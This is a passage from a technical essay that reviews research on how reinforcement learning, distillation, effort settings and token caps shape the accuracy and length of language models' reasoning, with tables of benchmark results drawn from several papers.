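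*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proposes *Cover@τ*, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts, rather than at least once. The paper shows that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1) that concentrate near τ = 0 as k grows. Averaged over five kinds of mathematics problem from the OMEGA collection, the starting model solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts and 1.1% in at least four fifths. After standard RL training, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. Here RL training mainly improved reliability, which pass@256 barely measures.

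Wen and colleagues instead had a second model check the reasoning, and counted an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought were right. On this score, which they call CoT-Pass@k, a 32-billion-parameter RL-trained model stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (September 2026), an audit of the score, found that the check matters less for newer models. The average difference between CoT-Pass@k and plain pass@k fell from 19.7 points to 4.1 from one generation of models to the next. The check did separate the two scores on Qwen2.5 base models, the kind Wen's group had tested, so their objection to Yue's comparison is still reasonable for models of that age.

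### One long chain or several short ones

Even with a perfect judge to pick out correct answers, many short attempts can be far less effective than one long chain of the same total length. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds about once in a thousand tries, so solving the problem this way takes about 10,000 steps. A model that can recognise a wrong step and redo it needs about 20 steps. In *Let Me Think!* (2025), Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues prove that there is an exponential gap of this kind for some problems about whether two points in a network are connected, and confirm it in experiments.

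Experiments at equal token totals mostly favour one long chain of thought over parallel attempts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma 3, a Google model, on tasks that need many simple steps in a row. It ran the model without a chain of thought, with enough parallel attempts to match the tokens that its chain of thought used, and took a majority vote. The vote helped only marginally. *L1* (2025) also found majority voting almost always worse than longer reasoning at the same total. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), parallel attempts did better on AIME 2025, but the sequential method asked the model to answer again or review its last answer, up to eight times, rather than letting one chain of thought continue.

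Pass@k is therefore an unreliable estimate of the base-at-length score. It assumes a perfect judge, which makes it too high, but the attempts can't build on one another, which may make it too low. These errors may not cancel, so pass@k isn't a reliable upper or lower bound either.

### Matching the total number of tokens

The curves in Yue et al. compare the models at equal numbers of attempts (k), so wherever RL training lengthened the answers, the RL-trained model used more tokens. Matching total tokens in those cases would give the base model more attempts, and it would overtake the RL-trained model at a smaller token budget.

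*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, compares models at equal total token use. It plots pass@k against tokens spent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and for DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. The thinking and non-thinking models performed comparably on MATH-500, but the thinking models did better on AIME 2024 and led by more on AIME 2025. The paper shows these results as curves without giving the scores.

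The parity on MATH-500 may be partly because the test is too easy to distinguish the models. In Yue's run, a 7-billion-parameter base model had a pass@256 of 96%. Shojaee and colleagues offer two explanations for the widening gap. The newer problems may demand more reasoning, or fewer of them may have leaked into the models' training text. They note that people did better on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, which counts against the first explanation.

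"The Illusion of Thinking" uses four puzzles to control difficulty directly. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, adding a disk makes the solution longer without changing the rules. On small puzzles, the non-thinking models did as well as the thinking models or better with the same number of tokens. The thinking models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed on large ones however many tokens they had.

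The two modes of Claude 3.7 have the same RL training, though, and differ in whether they use a few long chains or many short answers. The DeepSeek models do differ in RL training, but V3 isn't a clean base model because it learned partly from R1's outputs. The widening gap is good evidence that long chains do something that repeated short attempts can't, but it doesn't show how well a model without RL training would use a long chain.

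## Long reasoning learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning

Separate attempts can't build on one another, so they don't show what a base model could do with one long chain of thought. A base model can instead learn to write long chains through *distillation*, in which it (the *student*) imitates another model (the *teacher*). The student can then write chains of thousands of tokens without having had any RL, so its score looks like a candidate for the missing cell in the four-cell table, the base-at-length score.

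### How a student learns from a teacher

Usually the teacher attempts each problem several times, and researchers throw out the attempts with wrong answers. Each remaining attempt, chain of thought included, is a *trace*. The student trains on the traces much as it once trained on ordinary text, by adjusting its parameters to lower

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

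where x is the problem, y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the trace, and p is the probability the student gives to each token. There is no reward, and the student's own attempts play no part. According to *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026), students can also pick up a teacher's habit of reasoning for longer than necessary.

DeepSeek made its R1 distilled models by imitation, training smaller open models on 800,000 of R1's responses. Chen, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning*, tested three of them on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which some people always lie and the rest always tell the truth. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 87.4% of the puzzles, against 25.6% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size. At 7 billion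 parameters the scores were 17.6% and 8.4%. R1 itself solved 96.8%. DeepSeek did not start from these ordinary models, so the comparisons only approximate the effect of the imitation training.

A much smaller set of traces can also work. Chen and colleagues cite strong results from s1, a model that Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained on 1,000 traces in January 2025. They also cite evidence that training on small sets works less well than RL for smaller models, such as a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

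### Similar extra length, different gains

If longer chains were what raised a distilled model's score, students that lengthened their chains by similar factors should gain similar amounts. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained four Qwen3 base models on the same 20,480 mathematics traces. The teacher was Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, and every trace had a correct answer. Each student went through the traces eight times, in 640 updates. These are the results on AIME 2024, averaged over ten attempts per problem with a cap of 32,768 tokens:

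| Student's parameters | Score before | Score after | Average tokens before | Average tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 5.7% | 5.0% | 7,100 | 29,900 |
| 4 billion | 11.0% | 30.7% | 3,800 | 23,200 |
| 8 billion | 12.0% | 47.7% | 4,600 | 19,200 |
| 14 billion | 14.7% | 66.0% | 3,900 | 16,900 |

After training, all four models used four to six times as many tokens. The largest gained 51 points, while the smallest did not improve. On one number theory problem, the smallest model found the right candidates early, then repeated the same check dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. The choice of teacher made less difference than the student's size. When trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1 instead, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 40.0%.

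How much extra tokens help also depends on the subject. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 29.1% to 31.0% while its answers grew from about 1,500 tokens to 17,200. The 14-billion-parameter model used a similar number of tokens and gained nearly 18 points.

Training on long chains lowered the smallest model's GPQA score from 14.3% to 9.4%. Ren and colleagues also trained it on the same traces with the thinking removed, leaving only the final worked solution. This raised its GPQA score to 27.1% and made its answers half as long as the base model's. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the small model may have learned little more from the short traces than to finish and pick an option.

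### Students learn length before they learn to use it

Ren and colleagues also tested the 14-billion-parameter student at several points during training:

| Updates | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7% | 3,900 | 77.8% | 1,100 |
| 20 | 25.7% | 24,900 | 68.2% | 22,900 |
| 80 | 50.7% | 19,100 | 91.3% | 6,300 |
| 640 | 66.0% | 16,900 | 95.1% | 5,300 |

After 20 updates, the model was writing about twenty times as much on MATH-500 and scoring almost 10 points lower. On AIME, its score had risen by 11 points, but it was using six times as many tokens. Over the remaining updates, its AIME score rose another 40 points while its reasoning chains got about a third shorter. Length also rose early and fell later in repeat runs with other random seeds.

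This gives two candidates for the base-at-length score on AIME, 25.7% and 66.0%. The lower score is the better guess if the cell stands for a base model that writes at length but has had almost no other training, and the higher score applies if it stands for a model that reasons well at length. But a model that reasons well at length has learned when to check a result and when to drop an approach, and in R1-Zero, RL made those habits frequent. Crediting the whole 51-point gain to length would therefore count the effect of learned skill as an effect of length.

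Two controls suggest that the student learned the skill from the exploratory part of the traces. Training the same model on the traces with the thinking removed raised its AIME score only from 14.7% to 17.0%, although the problems and final solutions were the same. Training it on traces from Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, raised the score to 41.7%. These traces contain trial, error and backtracking but no mathematics beyond arithmetic, so the student probably learned a way of working that it could apply to knowledge it already had.

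### Has the RL been removed or only moved?

The strongest objection to filling the cell with a distilled model's score is that the student, though never trained with RL itself, learns from traces written by a teacher, such as R1, that was. Without the teacher's RL, those traces would not exist. On this argument, distillation copies the result of RL done in another model.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tested this almost directly. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model and a version of it that had gone through RL training, and sampled 256 answers from each to every problem in a training set of 7,500. They then trained students on up to eight correct answers per problem:

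| Model | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 62.6% |
| Base model trained on its own correct answers | 63.4% |
| Base model trained on the RL-trained version's correct answers | 74.2% |
| RL-trained version | 74.8% |

Imitating the RL-trained version's answers gave the base model 11.6 of the 12.2 points that RL had added, while imitating its own answers gave it 0.8. Every answer in both training sets was correct, so selecting for correctness can't explain the difference. The RL-trained version's answers were also not noticeably longer than the base model's, so most of the transferred gain did not come from longer answers, and an analysis of added length would miss it.

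Training a model to imitate its own successes does little, even though RL also makes a model's own correct attempts more probable. RL draws new attempts after every update, so later updates learn from a better model's successes, whereas Kim and colleagues drew all the answers from the base model before training began. The benefit of RL probably comes largely from this repeated sampling, and a student that imitates the final model gets the outcome of all the rounds at once.

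Chen and colleagues ran a longer chain of experiments, in which they distilled, applied RL and then distilled again. The base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 23.8% on MATH-500. After they trained it on 690 traces from DeepSeek-R1, its score fell to 18.4%. RL training then raised it to 58.0%. Finally, they trained a fresh copy of the base model on 496 correct answers that the RL-trained model had produced near the end of its improvement. That copy scored 54.4% without any RL of its own.

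A student trained on 50,000 examples from the first kind of distillation still reached only 27.8%, so more data did not close the gap. The gap was wider on Knights and Knaves, where students trained on about 1,000 puzzles scored 17.0% with traces from R1 and 82.0% with traces from the small RL-trained model, under the same cap of 8,192 tokens. The small model was the better teacher here even though R1 is a much better solver. One likely reason is that R1's students wrote such long answers that they tended to hit the cap in the tests.

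Too little training could explain part of the failure with R1's traces. Chen and colleagues trained their student on those traces for only two passes, and Ren's 14-billion-parameter model also did worse on MATH-500 early in training before it recovered. A student that Chen's group deliberately overfitted to the same 690 traces scored 42.6%, well above the base model but 12 points below the student that imitated the RL-trained model.

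To explain the difference, Chen and colleagues define the *sample effect* of a response a to a problem s:

V(a, s) = g · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which the parameters move when the model trains on that response, and g is the direction that raises test accuracy fastest. If the two point the same way, V is large and the response is a good one to imitate. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that RL raises the average V of a model's correct responses, at least at first. In measurements on MATH, responses from the RL-trained model had about twice the effect of R1's. But the paper estimated g from the first 25 steps of an RL run on the base model, so in practice V measured how far imitation would push the model in the direction RL had already taken it. This fits the idea that distillation copies the result of RL. V also did not predict whether R1's long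 traces or short worked solutions would help more.

Ren and colleagues compared distillation with GRPO, the RL method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, by training the same 14-billion-parameter base model on the same pool of problems, with the same batch size and number of updates. The distilled model scored 66.0% on AIME 2024, and the GRPO model scored 19.7%. This gap doesn't show that imitation is better than RL. The comparison doesn't match total computation, as Ren and colleagues point out, and 640 updates is few beside the 10,400 steps of R1-Zero's run. The distilled model also had 20,480 finished traces from a larger reasoning model to learn from, and the comparison doesn't count the computation used to train that teacher.

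Imitation can also teach a student things that RL on the student could not. Kim and colleagues call comparing the two methods "apples-to-oranges" for this reason. They trained a student only on problems the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts, so that it could learn the teacher's reasoning style without learning new mathematics. Its MATH-500 score rose from 60% to 68%, but its lead over the base model disappeared as the number of attempts grew, as happens with RL. Of 18 problems that the base model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts, this student no longer solved seven. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size lost only two, and on AIME 2025 it still led the base model at 256 attempts, 70.0% to 56.7%.

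Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve only when the traces contain new knowledge. But DeepSeek's model had learned from 800,000 responses and Kim and colleagues' model from at most 30,000, so the amount of training data could also explain the result. The lead on AIME 2025 is four problems out of 30.

Whether a distilled model has had no RL therefore depends on which RL we include in r, the amount of RL on the accuracy surface. A company that already owns a strong teacher can reasonably include only the RL it must still pay for, so r is zero. Someone who wants to know what caused the progress since o1 should ask whether the traces could have existed without RL. For Kim's students they could not have, because training on the base model's own correct answers did not work.

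### Traces that no RL-trained model wrote

One could reply that RL is only one way to produce good traces. If people, search programs or prompted base models could write traces that worked as well as those from RL, long reasoning would not depend on RL, and a student model trained on those traces could serve as an example of long reasoning without it.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, used search programs. For Countdown and Sudoku, a program explored possible moves, and the researchers turned its path into a written solution that included a chosen number of wrong turns and retreats. A third task, ARC 1D, asks the model to infer a rule that transforms a row of numbers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on these traces and then gave it RL training. The model had already learned to follow instructions, but solved almost none of the problems at the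 start. After RL, the results were:

| Task | No wrong turns in the traces | Best number of wrong turns |
|---|---|---|
| ARC 1D | 90.8% | 90.8% (none) |
| Countdown | 38.9% | 69.7% (one) |
| Sudoku | 14.4% | 28.9% (five) |

On Sudoku, RL without program-written backtracking traces never got beyond a reward of 0.1, the credit for a correctly formatted answer. RL after training on error-free solutions also did worse than RL after training on the backtracking traces. So imitating these traces can teach a model something that RL then builds on, though the size of this interaction varies by task. All the scores were measured after RL, so they don't separate out the effect of imitation. To measure it, the researchers would have had to test the models between the two stages, preferably starting from a base model.

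Human-written solutions have given weak results so far. When Ren and colleagues replaced the teacher's traces with human-written solutions to the same problems, the 14-billion-parameter model's AIME score barely changed, from 14.7% to 14.0%, and its programming score fell by 17 points. In Chen's experiments, training on 900 worked solutions from the MATH data set raised a small model's score from 23.8% to 29.8%. Such solutions are short and leave out false starts, though, and Ren and colleagues describe theirs as uneven in quality, with steps missing. These experiments therefore don't test whether long human reasoning would help.

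LIMO (Ye and colleagues, 2025) is a more promising case. Kim and colleagues list it among projects in which people constructed examples of complex reasoning, and Chen and colleagues report that it raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to the performance of QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. This would answer the objection only if the examples were prepared without any RL-trained model. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was also not a plain base model.

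Students can learn from incorrect reasoning traces, which might make it easier to do without an RL-trained teacher. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 problems 16 times each with its long thinking switched off. They trained separate students on the resulting 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect traces. Students trained only on incorrect traces kept 94.7% of the gain on mathematics tests. Adding incorrect traces also helped when correct ones were scarce. A small student trained on 512 correct traces averaged 20.4% on five mathematics tests, and adding five times as many incorrect traces raised this to 26.4%.

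Yu and colleagues infer that students mainly learn how to organise their reasoning. The choice of text still matters, though. When Cai and colleagues paired each problem with the trace of a different problem, their models scored 0.0% even after RL. Yu's teacher was also a finished model that had already learned to reason, although it wasn't using its long thinking. Kim's base model, by contrast, learned almost nothing from correct answers it had written itself. In these two experiments, which model wrote the trace seems to matter more than whether its answer was right.

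A newer approach starts from the student's own attempts. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) describes REDIST, which collects these attempts, refines them, and selects the ones to train on. The rationale is that a better derivation does not always teach the student more, since a detailed derivation may come in a form the student finds hard to learn. Chen's results with R1 are consistent with this. Starting from the student's attempts makes the traces less dependent on a teacher's style, but the attempts still need improving, since the base model in Kim's experiment gained less than a point from its unimproved answers. If an RL-trained model does the refining, the student still benefits from that model's RL, though less of the text it learns from is the teacher's.

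## Effort settings and token caps within one model

Distillation changes a model's parameters, so a student differs from its base model in more than the length of its chains. To isolate length, researchers can take one finished model and vary how long it thinks before answering. The results trace a single accuracy-token curve, which is one slice of the accuracy surface. Every point on the curve comes from the same parameters and the same amount of RL training, but the usual ways of controlling length also change other things.

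### How to change the length of a model's thinking

An *effort setting* is an option, such as "low" or "high", that the user sends with the question. According to *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, GPT-5.6 (released in July 2026) has six settings: none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The model still determines how many tokens it uses to think about each problem, but it usually uses more at a higher setting.

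A *hard cap* is a limit on thinking tokens enforced by the software that runs the model. When the model reaches the limit, the software inserts a marker that ends the thinking, and the model has to answer with the reasoning it has so far. Until then, the model writes as it would without a cap, unless it has been told about the limit. If the model needs 1,000 thinking tokens for one problem and 5,000 for another, a cap of 2,000 doesn't affect the shorter chain and cuts off the longer one 40% of the way through.

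*Budget forcing*, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced with their s1 model, combines a token cap with a way of making reasoning chains longer. If the model is about to stop too early, the software adds the word "Wait" and the model continues. Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025), in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with 2 + 3 × (4 − 2). The model adds 2 and 3 first and gets 10. After "Wait", it applies the correct order of operations and changes the answer to 8.

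Researchers can cap reasoning tokens or append "Wait" to prolong reasoning in any model they can run themselves, including a base model. An effort setting usually works only because the developer trained the model to respond to it, so a base model doesn't have one.

### Scores by effort in 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. The player has to explore each game, work out its goal and reach it, and the score depends on how few actions this takes as well as on finishing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's September 2026 flagship at all six effort settings. ARC Prize ran each setting in two *harnesses*, a harness being the software that connects the model to the game. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also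 keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. The costs are for a whole run:

| Effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
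| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, each step up from "low" raised the score, but by less each time: 21.1 points, then 16.2, 4.5 and 3.4. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each model's effort levels as a line and notes that the lines typically flatten as thinking time increases. The exception here is "none", which beat "low" by almost 18 points. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. Perhaps Astra reasoned more in its visible notes when it had no hidden reasoning.

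Between "medium" and "max" effort, the Standard score rose by 24 points, yet the cost of the run fell by 46%. Each game takes many actions, so a model that uses more tokens per action may still use fewer in total if it needs fewer actions. This is a guess, because ARC Prize reports dollars per setting, not tokens. Either way, we can't use effort as a stand-in for t, the number of tokens per problem, on this test. Ord's method draws a line on which more accuracy takes more tokens, but a line through these scores plotted against cost would slope downward.

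In the Provider Adapter harness, raising the effort setting barely improved accuracy. The score was already 96.7% with no reasoning effort, which left little room to improve, and "xhigh" and "max" both scored slightly below "high". By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2, at 100%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also did no better with more effort on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of visual puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), it scored 97.5% at both "high" and "max". On 400 public puzzles, "high" solved 396 and "max" solved 395. The 97.5% score is also close to a ceiling, since ten models in ARC Prize's results share a top score of 98.5%. The tie therefore doesn't show that longer thinking would be useless on harder problems.

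On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the scores were 88.3% at "high" and 90.4% at "max". ARC Prize also published task-by-task results for 120 public puzzles. Both settings failed three puzzles, only "max" solved eight, and only "high" solved three. If the settings were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur about 23% of the time, so "max" could be ahead on these puzzles by luck. Luck may also explain some of the three puzzles that only "high" solved, because a model can solve a puzzle on one attempt and fail it on the next.

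The curve also looks flat in OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6. OpenAI reported that Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, scored 53.6 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks in 55 fields, 13.1 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At medium effort, Sol led by 11.4 points at roughly a quarter of Fable 5's estimated cost. By subtraction, Sol scored 51.9 at medium effort, 1.7 points below its best.

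The highest setting can be poor value when it adds only a small gain. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests on new models, found that Claude Opus 5 at "max" cost an average of $2.03 per task, compared with $1.80 for the older Claude Opus 4.8 at "max" and $1.53 for Claude Sonnet 5. At "high" and "xhigh", Opus 5 could outperform both at a lower cost per task.

### What effort changes besides length

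An effort setting is an instruction that the model has learned to follow, and the number of tokens is one result of following it. An effort curve plots accuracy A(e) against average tokens T(e), both of which depend on the setting e. At low effort a model may use the quickest method, while at high effort it may try two methods and compare them. In that case the low-effort answer is a different piece of reasoning, not an early part of the high-effort answer.

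In *BudgetThinker*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe how training can produce this kind of control. They took two small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and added a line to each training problem asking for an answer within B tokens, where B was the length of the example solution rounded up to the next 50. The examples included both long reasoning traces and short worked solutions, each with a matching limit. They then used RL to reward correct answers and, to a lesser degree, answers that ended close to B. While the finished model writes, the software inserts a marker at each eighth of the budget to show how much is left. The same parameters therefore produce different reasoning for different values of B. Commercial developers may train their effort settings in other ways, but a model that responds to a setting has still learned several ways of working.

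High settings can also add things other than thinking. *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (Tarre, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 has an "ultra" mode, in which four agents work in parallel by default. The "max" setting gives the model more time to reason, run checks and revise its approach. A check may involve running a program, and the output gives the model information it couldn't have got by thinking longer. Users can also choose a "pro" mode, which is separate from the effort level and uses more tokens. Because "ultra" uses several agents, its scores don't belong on the same curve as scores from a single chain of thought, even if a chart plots both against tokens.

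With Astra's parameters and effort setting fixed, changing the harness at "max" raised its score from 62.7% to 98.6%. This 36-point gain is larger than the 24 points Astra gained between "medium" and "max" in the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings kept the model's earlier reasoning and summarised the history when it became too long. Sol scored about three times as high, with fewer output tokens and less reasoning per action, because it could build on what it had already worked out about each game. A token-matched comparison of two models on a long task should therefore also match how much of their earlier reasoning and history is available to them.

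Even a perfect effort curve describes only one trained model. It fills the bottom row of the four-cell table but adds nothing to the base model's row, so it can't show how much of the gain from longer thinking depends on RL.

### Why long answers look worse

Some researchers skip the controls and look at the answers a model has already written, comparing the accuracy of long ones with the accuracy of short ones. This misleads, as it did with R1-Zero's wrong answers, because harder problems get longer chains. Here is an invented model on a test with equal numbers of easy and hard problems:

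| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 500 tokens, 90% right | 2,000 tokens, 94% right |
| Hard problems | 4,000 tokens, 20% right | 16,000 tokens, 40% right |

At low effort, the model's long answers are right 20% of the time and its short ones 90%, because the long answers are to harder problems. When the same model thinks four times as long about the same problems, it does better on both the hard problems and the easier ones.

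Comparing several attempts at the same problem only partly removes the bias. An attempt that finds the right method early can stop, while one that has gone wrong may keep looking, so the long attempts can contain more failures even if the extra tokens helped some of them succeed. To measure the effect of length, researchers have to set it themselves, with a token cap or an effort setting, and score every problem. Scoring only the answers that finish under a cap would bring the bias back, because those are mostly answers to easy problems.

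The average gain also depends on the mix of problems. Over the whole invented test, the model's score rises from 55% at 2,250 tokens to 67% at 9,000 tokens, a gain of 6 points per doubling. The easy problems gain 2 points per doubling and the hard ones gain 10, so the overall slope fits neither group. A test with more hard problems would give the same model a steeper curve.

### Forcing a model to think longer

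Tarunokusumo and Cunha forced Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model with no training in long reasoning, to keep thinking past the point where it would have stopped. On each of the 1,319 school word problems in the GSM8K test set, they gave it up to 256 tokens of thinking, added "Wait", gave it up to 256 more, and repeated this for up to 16 steps. The model then had up to 512 tokens for its final answer.

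| Thinking | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No forcing | 508 | 58% |
| 1 step | 224 | 32% |
| 2 steps | 389 | 42% |
| 4 steps | 726 | 50% |
| 8 steps | 1,493 | 53% |
| 16 steps | 3,389 | 52% |

Accuracy rises 21 points from one step to eight, but most of that rise recovers accuracy lost when the one-step limit cut the model off too early. Compared with letting the model stop on its own, 16 steps used more than six times as many tokens and lowered accuracy by 6 points, or about 80 problems. Doubling the length of each step did not fix this, as 16 of the longer steps used 5,494 tokens and reached 53% accuracy.

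The loss probably has more than one cause. At 16 steps, about half of the steps were incomplete, so the model was often interrupting one line of reasoning to begin another. Models can also reach a correct answer and then replace it with a wrong one as they continue reasoning. In an example from Tarunokusumo and Cunha's experiments, the model had to calculate how much feed a flock of chickens should get in the last of three daily meals. It reached the right answer, 20 cups, but then reconsidered the meaning of "meal", divided the 20 cups by three, and gave 6.67 as its final answer.

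This is one of the few direct attempts at the base-at-length score. For this model the score would be 52% or 53%, below the 58% it gets at its natural length. If the gain from longer chains is counted first, it is therefore negative, as we should expect if a model has to learn to use long chains before they help. But adding "Wait" is a crude way to lengthen reasoning, and a better method might have produced a higher score, so the figure is closer to a lower bound than an estimate. The model is also very small, and it was not a plain base model.

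### Reinforcement learning and tight caps

A cap can also show what RL does for a model that has to work within one. Tarunokusumo and Cunha trained the same small model to imitate 525 long reasoning traces, and then gave a copy of the result RL training on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The RL attempts could be at most 512 tokens long, and the reward favoured shorter correct answers. These are the two models' scores, with average tokens in brackets:

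| Thinking | Imitation only | Imitation, then RL | RL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 32% (638) | 43% (268) | +11 points |
| 4 steps | 54% (1,317) | 65% (677) | +11 points |
| No forcing | 67% (5,158) | 65% (669) | −2 points |

The RL-trained model led the imitation-only model by 11 points under the tighter token caps and trailed it by 2 points without them. When the two models were matched on average tokens instead, at about 650 per problem, the RL-trained model scored 65% and the imitation-only model 32%, a lead of 33 points. The measured lead therefore depends on how one equalizes the models' tokens.

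The one-step and unforced rows also give a four-cell table like the one for R1-Zero, with removing the limit in place of lengthening the chains. RL alone adds 11 points, removing the limit alone adds 35, and doing both adds 33, so the interaction is 33 − 11 − 35 = −13 points. RL made extra length less necessary here, whereas it made extra length more useful in the invented figures for R1-Zero. The imitation-only model needed more than 5,000 tokens to reach its score, and the RL-trained model came close to that score with 669. The sign of the interaction can therefore depend on what the RL rewards. It also depends on the test, since both models levelled off just below 70% on GSM8K, which Tarunokusumo and Cunha attribute to the model's small size.

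Much of the gain under a cap may come from learning to finish in time. With one thinking step, 75% of the imitation-only model's steps were incomplete, compared with 37% of the RL-trained model's. BudgetThinker gives a closer look at this, because Wen, Wu and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model in stages with smaller and smaller budgets, and tested it on MATH-500 after each stage:

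| RL so far, by token budget | Accuracy at a cap of 2,000 | Accuracy at a cap of 10,000 | Answers that ended within 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 79.6% | 84.6% | 47.0% |
| then 4,000 | 80.0% | 86.4% | 62.8% |
| then 3,000 | 80.0% | 87.2% | 66.4% |
| then 2,000 | 83.6% | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| then a mixture | 81.6% | 87.4% | 79.8% |

The table shows a small part of a measured accuracy surface, with the amount of RL varying by row and the token cap by column. RL raised the share of answers the model finished within 2,000 tokens from 47% to 87% after four stages, but it improved accuracy much less. With one answer to each of 500 problems, the standard error of each score is about 1.7 points, so most of the differences between rows could be chance. The gain from the larger cap fell from 5 points after the first stage to 1.6 after the fourth, but that drop could also be chance.

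The researchers also trained a version without the RL stage, and the version with RL beat it on MATH-500 at every cap they tested. On AIME 2024, they compared the finished model with the distilled model they had started from, averaging each score over 64 attempts per problem. The finished model scored 16.3% and the original 14.8% at a cap of 2,000 tokens, and both scored 28.9% at a cap of 10,000 tokens.

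## Reinforcement learning that shortens the chain of thought

In R1-Zero and many later runs, accuracy and chain length rose together, so RL might raise scores mainly by getting models to write more. Researchers can test this by changing the reward to favour short answers. If a model then solves more problems with fewer tokens, the gain can't come from extra length.

### Putting length into the reward

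A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one treats a right answer of 1,000 tokens and one of 10,000 alike. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, subtract a penalty that grows with length:

R = 1{correct} × (1 − α σ((L − mean) / SD))

Here 1{correct} is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L is the answer's length in tokens. The mean and standard deviation (SD) are taken over the correct attempts at the same problem, so an answer to a hard problem doesn't lose reward just because the problem needs a long chain. The sigmoid σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α, which is below 1, sets the strength of the penalty.

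Suppose α is 0.2 and a model makes four attempts at a problem. Two are right, at 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, so their mean length is 2,000 and the standard deviation is 1,000. The short right answer gets a reward of 0.946, the long one 0.854, and the wrong ones 0. The algorithm then subtracts the average of the other three rewards from each reward, which gives +0.66 for the short right answer, +0.54 for the long one and −0.60 for each wrong one. Training makes both right answers more likely, the short one slightly more so.

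Now suppose all four attempts are right, two at each length. Under a plain 0-or-1 reward, the model would learn nothing from this problem. With the penalty, the short answers get +0.06 and the long ones −0.06, so training makes the long answers less likely even though they are correct. On problems that a model always solves, this reward varies only with length.

GRPO, the method behind R1-Zero, also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. That would turn +0.06 and −0.06 into +1 and −1, and the result would be the same however small α was. Arora and Zanette left this step out because they found that it shortened answers so fast that accuracy fell sharply.

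*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes other forms of length penalty. Some methods rank correct answers by length, some adjust the penalty to the model's current accuracy, and some limit it to prevent a "length collapse" early in training. The crudest form is a cap on length, with no reward for attempts that exceed it.

### Accuracy after a length penalty

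Arora and Zanette ran only 100 RL steps on two small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. With α at 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers on MATH-500 shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,600, and accuracy fell by 2.2 points. With α at 0.2, its answers on AIME 2024 shrank by 27% and accuracy fell by 4 points. The same setting removed 83% of the tokens on GSM8K's school word problems. Arora and Zanette suggest that reasoning models waste more tokens on easy problems.

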